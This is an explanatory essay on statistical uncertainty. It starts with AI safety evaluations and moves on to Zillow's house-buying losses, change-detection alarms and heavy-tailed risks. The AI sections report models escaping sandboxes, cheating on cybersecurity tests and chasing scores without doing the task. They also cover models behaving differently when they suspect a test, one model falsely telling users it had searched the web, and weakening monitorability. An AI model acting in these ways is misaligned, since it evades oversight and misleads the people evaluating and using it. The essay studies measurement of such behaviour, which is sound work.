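Anthropic published such a comparison when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an AI agent from reaching anything outside its task. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. A model failed if it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The intervals in the table assume each model attempted each of 1,800 independent scenarios once.

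| Model | Failure rate | Failures in 1,800 | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 | 2.4% to 4.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 | 4.1% to 6.2% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 378 | 19.1% to 23.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 | 36.7% to 41.3% |

These sandbox rates are mainly useful for comparing models. They don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, where few tasks require an escape. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That figure covers different behaviour and counts it per completion, so one kind of rate can't be converted into the other.

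### Which differences are real

The usual starting point for such comparisons is *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If two models have failure rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ on separate samples of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

For Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 this is 0.59 percentage points, so the gap of 0.2 points has a 95% margin of about 1.2 points on either side. The data are compatible with either model being the safer one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, each model would need

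$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}\approx 122{,}000$$

scenarios, about 68 times as many as Anthropic used. With 1,800 scenarios, the same 80% chance applies only when the failure rate rises from 3.1% to about 5%.

A difference of 0.2 points would change few release decisions. A developer usually wants to know whether the new model is appreciably worse, and the Swedish screening trial used a non-inferiority test to answer the same kind of question. Here the interval rules out that Mythos 5.2's failure rate is more than about 1 point higher than Opus 5.5's.

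The other gaps are larger. Mythos 5.2 failed 2 percentage points less often than Sonnet 5.5, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.3 points. Its advantage over Mythos 5 is clear. Even if the 1,800 scenarios carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, we would expect about 20 failures from Mythos 5 and about 2 from Mythos 5.2.

Comparing many models at once produces more false differences. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, counted how often five models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. All five percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model.

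Five models make ten pairs. If the runs are independent, the differences in three of the pairs are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But even if the models were equally good, ten comparisons would produce at least one such difference by chance much more often than 5% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5%. Only the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview meets this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.2%.

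Even that gap depends on the program that detected the violations. AISI checked the program against violations people had found by hand, but treats the rates as lower bounds because the program may miss some cases. The models broke the rules in different ways, some of which may be easier to detect. If the program caught 90% of GPT-5.4's violations and 60% of Mythos Preview's, the true counts would be about 74 and 62, and the difference would no longer be significant.

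### Repeating the same scenarios

Testers often run each scenario several times, because a model can act differently on each attempt. Runs of the same scenario form a group of related results. With 100 scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1+9\times0.5}\approx 182$$

Further runs of the same scenarios add almost no information. With $k$ scenarios and correlation $r$ between runs of the same scenario, the effective sample size approaches $k/r$ as the number of runs grows. That limit is 200 here, and writing another 100 scenarios would double it.

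Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan on how often models chase a high score without doing the assigned task. Across 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, and two Claude models did so 4.1% of the time. If each scenario were run once, a single failure would give a rate of 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, 25 scenarios give no more information than 50 independent runs, however often each is repeated. In 50 runs, these rates would mean 0.4 failures and about 2 failures. Chance could easily produce that difference, but it could not produce the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, which had a rate of 50.9%.

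Different scenarios can also be related. Suppose Anthropic's 1,800 scenarios were 180 situations with ten variants each, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.2. They would provide about as much information as 640 independent scenarios, and the interval for the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 would widen to include zero. Miller recommends standard errors that account for such groups, and found that on some popular tests these were more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors. When the standard error is three times as large, the test provides only as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

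How much repetition helps depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of test items from its performance on the wider population of similar items. With enough repeated runs, a tester can measure performance on 25 fixed scenarios to any desired precision. The limit of $k/r$ applies to claims about similar scenarios outside the test, which include nearly all safety claims.

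### Giving both models the same scenarios

The standard error above assumes that each model faced its own sample of scenarios. If both face the same ones, some of the variation cancels out, as it does when two weather models forecast the same storms. Let $b$ be the number of scenarios in which only model A fails and $c$ the number in which only model B fails. Scenarios in which both fail, or neither does, contribute nothing to the difference, which is $(b-c)/n$ with a standard error of about

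$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

Mythos 5.2 had about 56 failures and Opus 5.5 about 59. If their failures were independent, the models would share only about two, leaving $b+c$ at 111 and the margin at 1.1 points, almost the same as for separate samples. If they shared 30 failures, $b$ would be 26 and $c$ 29, and the margin would shrink to 0.8 points. The number of scenarios needed to detect a gap of 0.2 points would halve to about 60,000. Developers can make this calculation because they have the result for every scenario, but readers who see only the two percentages can't.

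Miller found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the same questions, but on tests of ability, where hard questions are hard for most models. Models' safety failures may overlap less. If a model fails at random in 3% of runs whatever the scenario, pairing its results with another model's by scenario doesn't make the comparison more precise.

When $b$ and $c$ are small, an exact test is better. If the models are equally safe, either one is equally likely to be the one that failed in each scenario where they differ, so $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $b+c$ trials and a probability of one half. If they differ in five scenarios and the same model failed in all five, the p-value is 6%, however many scenarios the test contained.

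### Small tests

Miller's formulas use the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against in tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In a comparison, it can suggest a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose one model fails in none of 100 scenarios and another fails in 4 of a separate 100. The normal interval for the gap is 0.2 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero. But if the models were equally safe, all four failures would fall on the same model about 12% of the time, which is the p-value from Fisher's exact test. That test is somewhat cautious, but it is much more accurate than the normal interval, which assigns no uncertainty to the model without failures.

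Hierarchical models handle repeated runs, shared scenarios and small samples together. A simple version gives each model a general tendency to fail and each scenario its own difficulty. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ fails in scenario $j$,

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\alpha_i+u_j,\qquad u_j\sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

The difference between two models' values of $\alpha_i$ compares them on equally difficult scenarios, and $\tau$ measures how much the scenarios vary. More levels can represent groups of related scenarios. In 2025, researchers at AISI released HiBayES, software for fitting such statistical models, partly because tests of AI agents are expensive and often short. With only a few failures, though, the data provide little information about $\tau$, and the answer depends on the prior distribution the analyst chose for it.

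### When the model suspects a test

Larger samples and better formulas reduce noise, but a safety test can also be biased if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

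To see what this could do to a failure rate, let $a_T$ be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, and $a_U$ the share of ordinary use in which it does the same. Let $r_1$ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and $r_0$ its rate when it doesn't. The test measures $a_T r_1+(1-a_T)r_0$, and the rate in use on the same mix of tasks is $a_U r_1+(1-a_U)r_0$. Subtracting gives the bias:

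$$(a_T-a_U)(r_1-r_0)$$

The bias is zero if suspicion doesn't change behaviour, even when the model suspects a test every time. It is also zero if the model is just as suspicious in real use as in tests. AISI's 96% is an estimate of $a_T$ and doesn't measure the other three quantities. Without knowing how often the model mistakes real use for a test, we can't tell from the 96% how well it distinguishes the two, since a model that called every conversation a test would recognise 100% of tests.

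A high $a_T$ leaves room for a large bias. For example, a model might suspect a test in 96% of test runs and fail in 3.1% of all test runs. If suspicion makes no difference, $r_0$, the failure rate when the model doesn't suspect a test, is also 3.1%. If the model never fails when it suspects a test, all its failures came from the other 4% of runs, and $r_0$ is about 78%. If it fails only when it suspects a test, $r_0$ is zero. A million more runs would make the 3.1% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range for $r_0$.

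To measure how suspicion affects behaviour, researchers have to change the suspicion and keep the scenario the same. Simply comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones can mislead, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most likely to provoke misbehaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic did this in 2025 by suppressing patterns inside the network associated with fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so test awareness explained only part of its improvement. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced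 it. On this evidence, $r_1$ is below $r_0$, so tests make models look safer than they are.

OpenAI found a bias in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in real cases that called for a similar decision. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

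The real cases may have been easier, which would produce the same gap. Matching test cases to real ones is as difficult here as matching Waymo's trips to human driving, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment on the test scenarios themselves. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the correct objective and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one. For example, an agent that thinks a test is about persistence might ignore a warning that it would otherwise heed. The share of runs in which a model suspects a test therefore predicts bias poorly unless there is also some record of what the model thinks the test is for.

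### How suspicion affects comparisons

Subtracting two models' failure rates cancels any bias they share, but models differ in how often they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with the model. Investigators read the model's internal activity during automated audits and scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Scores were high in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

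These shares come from a different test, but applying them to the sandbox results gives a sense of scale. If we make the extreme assumption that a model never fails in runs where awareness affects its choices, we can divide each model's failure rate by its share of remaining runs, which gives 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5. This reverses the order of the two models, and running 122,000 scenarios would not remove this source of uncertainty about their ranking.

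The evidence for an improvement over Mythos 5.1 is much stronger. On the same assumption, Mythos 5.1 would have failed in 32% of the remaining runs, and raising its awareness from 35% to 43% would have lowered its measured failure rate from 21% to about 18%. Awareness would have had to rise to about 90% to lower that rate to 3.1%. AISI's figure of 96% is higher, but it can't replace the 43% in this calculation because it counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whatever it then did.

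The post mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting how common test awareness is while giving little or no estimate of the size or direction of its effect on Mythos 5.2. The criticism is fair, because $r_1-r_0$ cannot be inferred from how common awareness is. Awareness may also be more common than the measurements suggest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its safety case, and Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that the company considers its tools for measuring awareness imperfect. Anthropic still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour from Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low, relying also on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside tests and research into the model's internal workings.

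One remedy is to make tests look more like real use, which brings $a_T$ closer to $a_U$. AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments. If the two shares were equal, this bias would disappear, even if the model behaved quite differently when it suspected a test.

### Checking predictions against real use

Developers can check for bias directly by predicting a failure rate before release and measuring it afterwards. OpenAI did this with a method that replays past users' conversations and has the new model rewrite the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study covered four GPT-5 models, 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data from real use. They analysed the other three models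 after the results were known, which is weaker evidence.

When the frequency of a problem changed significantly from one model to the next, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Standard tests did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. These percentages could come from as few as 13 changes, with 12 predicted correctly by the replayed conversations and 7 by the standard tests. With only 13, the exact confidence interval for the 92% would run from 64% to nearly 100%, and a paired test would not establish that replaying was better. The same percentages from a larger number of changes would be much stronger evidence.

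Replaying real conversations also makes the model less likely to recognize a test, since it receives an ordinary user request. When OpenAI asked a model whether it was in a test, the model identified standard safety tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time. Because the conversations are real, replaying them can also expose problems nobody thought to test for. For example, GPT-5.1 had used its browser tool as a calculator while telling users it had searched the web, and the researchers believe replaying would have caught this before release.

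Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. If the 1.3 million conversations were divided equally, each model had 325,000, and a problem that never appeared could still occur as often as once in about 108,000 replies. Rewriting one reply also cannot show how a model behaves over a long task, where it acts on the results of its own earlier steps. The sandbox scenarios and OpenAI's agent tests both involve such tasks, so the good results from replaying conversations don't apply to them.

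A biased test can still rank models correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested can push measured failure rates up or down, but reports that models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use. This supports using tests to choose between models whose rates are far apart. It gives much less support for choosing between models with rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, because a small difference in bias would be enough to reverse their order.

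Failure rates measured in real use can also be inaccurate, because developers depend on automated monitors to find the failures. A monitor is usually another language model that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. If monitors catch a smaller share of failures with each new model, the observed rate could fall while the true rate stayed the same. A prediction that matched the observed rate would then underestimate the true rate.

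## Zillow's house buying: when a good average record misleads

Developers of language models depend on monitors to detect failures. Zillow, an American property website, had a far more dependable check on its predictions. From 2018 it bought houses at prices that an algorithm helped to set, repaired them and resold them, and each resale showed whether it had paid too much. The record looked good until the summer of 2021. That November, Zillow closed the business, called Zillow Offers, after heavy losses.

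### Six good quarters and a bad one

The table comes from the quarterly accounts in Zillow's annual report for 2021 (*Form 10-K*). The figures cover the part of the company that contained Zillow Offers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the houses and their repairs.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ million | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 770 | 4.4% |
| Spring 2020 | 454 | 4.3% |
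| Summer 2020 | 187 | 2.2% |
| Autumn 2020 | 304 | 7.6% |
| Early 2021 | 704 | 8.5% |
| Spring 2021 | 777 | 9.0% |
| Summer 2021 | 1,186 | −20.0% |

Over the first six quarters, the margin averaged 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. The seventh quarter's margin was more than nine standard deviations below that average.

The loss came from houses that Zillow had not yet sold. A company has to write down unsold inventory once it expects to sell it for less than it cost, and Zillow wrote down its houses by $304 million when it announced the closure (Zillow, 2021). Without the write-down, the summer margin would have been about 5.7%, close to the earlier average. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 houses that quarter and sold 3,032, so most of its recent purchases were not yet in the record of completed sales.

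Gross margin also leaves out staff, selling and interest costs. After those costs, the same part of the company had already lost $118 million before tax in the first half of 2021. Its loss for the whole year was $881 million, including $408 million of write-downs.

Zillow's forecast of its remaining losses was also wrong, this time because it was too pessimistic. In November it expected to write down another $240 million to $265 million by the end of the year. In a February letter to shareholders, Zillow (2022) reported that it had written down only $93 million because houses had resold for more than it expected.

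### The public estimate, the offer and the decision to buy more

Zillow's best-known algorithm is the Zestimate, a free estimate of what a home is worth today. The annual report gives its median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes that are not. The second figure is more relevant because many owners who sell to such companies never list their homes, so there is no asking price to help estimate the value. If errors follow a normal distribution, a median error of 7.26% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10.8%.

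Even that figure may understate the true error. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) argues that published estimates influence the sale prices against which the algorithm's accuracy is measured. If buyers and sellers move the price a quarter of the way towards the estimate, for example, a true error of 8% will appear as 6%.

Buying a house to resell requires predicting its future price as well as estimating its current value. On a call with investors, Zillow (2021) explained that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. An accurate estimate of today's value does not show where the market will be in six months, so the Zestimate's published errors did not measure the risk in Zillow Offers.

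People also influenced the offers. According to investors' allegations summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022), a pricing expert normally adjusted the Zestimate, and computer models then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change. The investors also alleged that in February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as an initial offer in some markets, without an expert's adjustment.

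By then, the investors say, Zillow was missing its purchasing targets and had concluded that its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. Managers responded with Project Ketchup, a programme that allegedly added an average of 4% to 8% to offers between about June and August. Purchases rose from an average of 1,823 houses a quarter to 7,359. The company also cut what it paid for renovations, and contractors began refusing jobs, which left more houses unsold for longer.

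Zillow replies that these additions were the same kind of change as other adjustments to its pricing models, and that it was responding to demand in a competitive market. The court let most of the case proceed, but at that stage it had to assume that the allegations were true. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a judge has set the trial for September 2027.

### Competing explanations of the loss

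Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. The company had aimed to keep its return on each house within 2% of breaking even. In the spring of 2021 it made 5.8%, and in the last quarter it lost 6.2%. Barton told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we ever expected possible". He also cited shortages of labour and materials, but said it would be naive to assume that disruptions like the pandemic wouldn't happen again.

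Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research company Zonda, put more weight on the pandemic. In Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*, Wolf said that "COVID broke our models" and that the models' failure was not very surprising.

The investors blame managers for overriding the models. If offers were 4 to 8 points too high, that would account for a third to two-thirds of the 12-point fall in returns. But the models' prices had apparently been too low before managers raised offers, so some of the increase may have been justified at the time.

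Analysts at Bank of America also thought Zillow had overpaid. Fortune (2021) describes their study of more than 300 houses that Zillow had bought and was trying to resell. In Austin, its purchase prices implied that the houses had gained 27% a year since their previous sale, compared with about 6% a year for the local market over five years. The sample left out houses that had already sold, which were probably the better purchases, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

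The available figures can't show how much each cause contributed, because forecasting error, higher offers and renovation delays all affected the same houses in the same months. Any of them could also have made the others worse. For example, a house that waits longer for repairs has more time to lose value.

### Thousands of houses, one housing market

A company that buys thousands of houses might expect its errors to cancel out. Errors about individual houses do, but an error about the whole market does not. Write the percentage error on house $i$ as $M+u_i$, where $M$ is the same for every house and $u_i$ belongs to that house alone. If they have standard deviations $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_u$, the average error over $n$ houses has variance

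$$\sigma_M^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n}$$

Suppose $\sigma_u$ is 8% and $\sigma_M$ is 3%. With 7,000 houses, the second term almost vanishes, because 8% divided by $\sqrt{7{,}000}$ is about 0.1%. The first term doesn't shrink, so the average error still has a standard deviation of 3%.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion. A 3% error on that sum is $84 million. If the errors on individual houses had been independent, the typical error on the total would have been under $3 million.

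The errors on any two houses have a correlation of $9/(9+64)$, or 0.12, and the effective sample size is about 8. A quarter with thousands of sales provides close to a single observation of the market error itself.

Zillow's six good quarters therefore provided only about six observations. Even if these were independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of 2.7 points calculated from them would have a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 6.7 points. They probably weren't independent, because home prices were rising through most of the period. Jeremy Wacksman, then the chief operating officer, told an investment conference in September 2021 that a good part of the spring profit had come from rising prices.

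A shared error also made Zillow's target hard to meet. If the company's market forecasts had an error with a standard deviation of 3%, its average return would stay within 2 points of the expected value in only about half of all quarters, however many houses it bought. To stay within 2 points 95% of the time, the company would have had to reduce that standard deviation to about 1%. Buying in many cities reduces the effect of errors about individual cities, but not of errors about the national market, which depends on things like mortgage rates.

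### Owners who know more than the algorithm

An algorithm can be right on average across all houses and still overpay for the ones its owner buys. Suppose errors are symmetric, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 8%, and the company offers exactly what it estimates. Owners who know what their houses are worth will reject offers that are too low and accept those that are too high. The average overpayment on a normally distributed error is then

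$$E[e \mid e>0]=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

or 6.4%. Economists call this adverse selection.

Lowering the offers cannot make the business profitable if owners never sell for less than their house is worth, because they would accept only the offers that were still too high. Instant buyers depend on owners who will give up some money to sell quickly. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that such companies paid 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable houses.

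The next table assumes that every owner knows the true value of their house and will accept up to 5% less for a quick sale. The company offers its estimate minus a discount.

| Discount from estimate | Owners who accept, 8% error | Average price against true value, 8% error | Owners who accept, 4% error | Average price against true value, 4% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.6% above | 89% | 0.8% above |
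| 5% | 50% | 1.4% above | 50% | 1.8% below |
| 10% | 27% | 0.1% below | 11% | 3.1% below |
| 15% | 11% | 1.2% below | 0.6% | 3.7% below |

With an error of 8%, the company barely breaks even at a discount of 10%, before paying for repairs or staff. Halving the error to 4% lets it make money at a discount of 5% and still buy from half the owners it makes offers to.

Real owners don't know the exact value of their houses. If what they know has a correlation of only 0.5 with the algorithm's error, the first calculation gives an overpayment of 3.2% instead of 6.4%. But owners do know about things like a damp basement or noisy neighbours, which an algorithm is likely to miss.

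Buchak and colleagues found signs that instant buyers knew about this danger. Standard property details explained over 80% of the variation in the prices of houses these companies traded, compared with 68% for other houses. The companies avoided the quarter of houses that were hardest to value, and earned their lowest returns on the difficult houses they did buy. Tomasz Piskorski, a co-author of the paper, says in an article for Columbia Business School that a valuation error just above 5% can make the business collapse.

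That article presents Zillow's exit as something the research had anticipated, but according to Stanford GSB the research used data from 2013 to 2018, and Zillow Offers only opened in 2018. The research did identify a real weakness. However, selection of this kind reduces profits steadily, so it cannot by itself explain why returns fell by 12 points within two quarters. Raising the offers could have made the selection suddenly worse. In the table, cutting the discount from 10% to 5% nearly doubles the number of sellers and turns a tiny gain into a loss.

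To measure this bias, a company has to calculate its error on the houses it bought. The Zestimate's published error covers a much wider set of homes, whose owners did not sell because of a generous offer from Zillow. If the company raises its offers, different owners will accept them, so even its error on past purchases may no longer apply.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

A record also loses its value when the conditions behind it change. If the change is gradual, it is usually enough to choose the averaging window as described for hurricane forecasts. If the mix of cities changes, each city needs a separate rate, as with Waymo. An abrupt change needs an alarm, which is hard to make sensitive without causing constant false alarms.

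The oldest alarm is Walter Shewhart's control chart, from 1924. An operator plots each period's count and investigates any count more than three standard deviations above the mean. For the system that fails on average once a month, the mean and standard deviation are both 1, so the limit is 4 and five failures in a month set off the alarm.

A control chart treats each month separately, so it ignores a run of slightly bad months. The cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. If $X_t$ is the number of failures in month $t$, the operator calculates

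$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+X_t-k)$$

and investigates when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ lies between the normal rate and the rate the operator wants to detect. Ordinary months pull the sum back to zero, and a higher failure rate makes it climb. The table compares two control charts with a cumulative sum that has $k=2$ and $h=3$.

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay if the rate doubles | Average delay if the rate triples |
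|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more failures in a month | 4.4 years | 7 months | 2.8 months |
| Five or more failures in a month | 23 years | 19 months | 5.4 months |
| Cumulative sum | 13 years | 9 months | 3.4 months |

The cumulative sum gives about a third as many false alarms as the stricter chart in the first row, but its delay is roughly two months longer. All of the rules are slow, and the system will have failed about 19 times by the time the cumulative sum detects a doubling.

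Detection takes a certain number of failures, so the delay grows as failures become rarer. If each period lasted 23 weeks (the average gap between Waymo's serious crashes), the same cumulative sum would take about four years to detect that the crash rate had doubled.

Some operators recalculate a confidence interval every month and check whether the old rate falls outside it. This produces too many false alarms, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance. Someone who keeps checking will eventually get an interval that excludes the true rate, even if nothing has changed.

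Darling and Robbins showed in 1967 how to build intervals that remain valid under continuous checking, now usually known as confidence sequences. For each candidate rate $\lambda_0$, the analyst compares how well it explains the data with how well a weighted average of other rates does:

$$R_t(\lambda_0)=\frac{\int L_t(\lambda)\,w(\lambda)\,d\lambda}{L_t(\lambda_0)}$$

Here $L_t(\lambda)$ is the probability of the failures so far if the rate is $\lambda$, and the weights $w(\lambda)$ add up to 1. If $\lambda_0$ is the true rate, $R_t$ has an expected value of 1 at every moment, like the holdings of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar. Such a gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The interval keeps every rate for which $R_t$ is below 20, so it has at least a 95% chance of never excluding the true rate.

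The confidence sequence is wider than the exact interval. With weights $w(\lambda)=e^{-\lambda}$, it runs from 0.37 to 2.11 failures a month after 12 failures in a year, compared with 0.52 to 1.75 for the exact interval. It also pools the whole record, so an operator who suspects a change on a known date, such as a software update, should start a new sequence from that date.

Zillow could not have detected the problem quickly by applying any of these methods only to completed sales, which came months after the purchases. The share of owners accepting its offers would have been a much faster signal. In the earlier table, raising offers by 5 points immediately increases that share from 27% to 50%. But accepted offers can rise for good reasons as well as bad ones. Zillow's managers attributed the growth in purchases to strong customer demand, while the investors say it came from the higher offers.

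### When a few losses make up most of the total

In the Zillow examples so far, extreme errors are rare enough that averages stabilize, even if the market error makes this slow. But in wars, epidemics and some large insurance claims, the loss from a single event can outweigh all the others combined.

The Pareto distribution is the standard model for such losses. With a minimum loss of 1 and exponent $\alpha$, the chance of a loss above $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$, and the mean is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ if $\alpha$ is above 1. When $\alpha=1.2$, the mean is 6, but half of all losses are below 1.8.

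Suppose one such loss occurs in each period. The chance that it exceeds 60 is $60^{-1.2}$, or 0.7%, so ten periods have a 93% chance of containing no loss that large. Yet losses above 60 account for a share of the mean equal to

$$60^{\,1-\alpha}=60^{-0.2}\approx 44\%$$

Records without such a loss have an expected average of about 3.4 instead of 6. An analyst who had seen only these ten periods would usually estimate the risk at little more than half its true size.

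The textbook 95% interval can fail to show how far the average is from the true mean, even when the sample represents the distribution fairly. Ten losses, one from the middle of each tenth of the distribution, have an average of 3.1 and an interval of 1.0 to 5.2, which excludes the true mean. The formula estimates the standard deviation from the data, but the true standard deviation is infinite when $\alpha$ is below 2, so the central limit theorem, which justifies the interval, doesn't apply.

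For Pareto losses with an exponent $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the error in the average shrinks slowly as data accumulates. With $n$ observations, it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$, which is $n^{-1/6}$ when $\alpha=1.2$. Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

Extreme-value methods estimate the shape of the tail first and derive the mean from it. The simplest is Hill's estimator, which uses the $k$ losses above a high threshold $u$:

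$$\hat\alpha=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(x_i/u)}$$

Taking logarithms stops the largest loss from dominating the estimate, which has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 losses and a true exponent of 1.2, a typical 95% interval for $\alpha$ is 0.96 to 1.44. The mean loss is 3.3 at the upper end of that interval and infinite at the lower end. With 1,000 losses, the range for the mean narrows to 4.6 to 9.0. The method is useful mainly because it shows this uncertainty, but it does so only if the tail has the assumed shape.

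### Taleb and Cirillo

Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader, and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo have argued that people routinely underestimate such risks by trusting historical averages. In 2016 they published an analysis of wars over the past 2,000 years. No war can kill more people than are alive, so the mean number of deaths must be finite, but the recorded deaths had such a heavy tail that an ordinary extreme-value fit gave no finite mean. They transformed the death counts so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, fitted the tail, and converted the result back. The estimated mean for very large wars was considerably higher than the average of those on record.

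They also found no trend in the time between large wars. They took this as evidence against the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim that violence has declined, because a few quiet decades are unremarkable when the worst wars are so rare. In reply to an earlier version of Taleb's criticism, Pinker had said that describing a decline does not mean promising that it will last, and that he had discussed the heavy tail of war deaths in his book. So part of the dispute is whether reporting a fall in the observed rate is a claim about the past or about the underlying risk.

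In 2020 Cirillo and Taleb extended the argument to epidemics, and with Yaneer Bar-Yam they argued that a single-number forecast of deaths is uninformative when the tail is this heavy. They recommended strong precautions while an outbreak is still small.

Álvaro Corral reanalysed the epidemic data and found that a power-law tail was possible but not established. A log-normal distribution, whose moments are all finite, could fit the data equally well. This is a sound objection to confident claims that the mean is infinite. It gives less reason to trust the historical average, because the mean of a log-normal distribution wide enough to resemble these data also depends heavily on rare events.

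Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner objected to the policy conclusion, arguing that anyone who considers the extreme outcomes of a disease should also consider those of the measures against it. This seems right. A heavy tail is a good reason for precaution when the precaution takes few resources and does limited harm, but it doesn't settle the choice between two options that could both go very badly.

A cap on losses reduces the need to know the shape of the tail. If insurance covers everything above 60 in the Pareto example, the policyholder's mean loss falls from 6 to 3.8 and the standard deviation becomes 7.1. The central limit theorem applies again, and the average over 100 periods has a relative standard error of about 19%. The insurer now bears the losses above 60 and has to estimate them to set a premium. The cap also depends on the insurer's ability to pay, and an insurer that covers many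 firms against the same disaster may be unable to pay when it happens.
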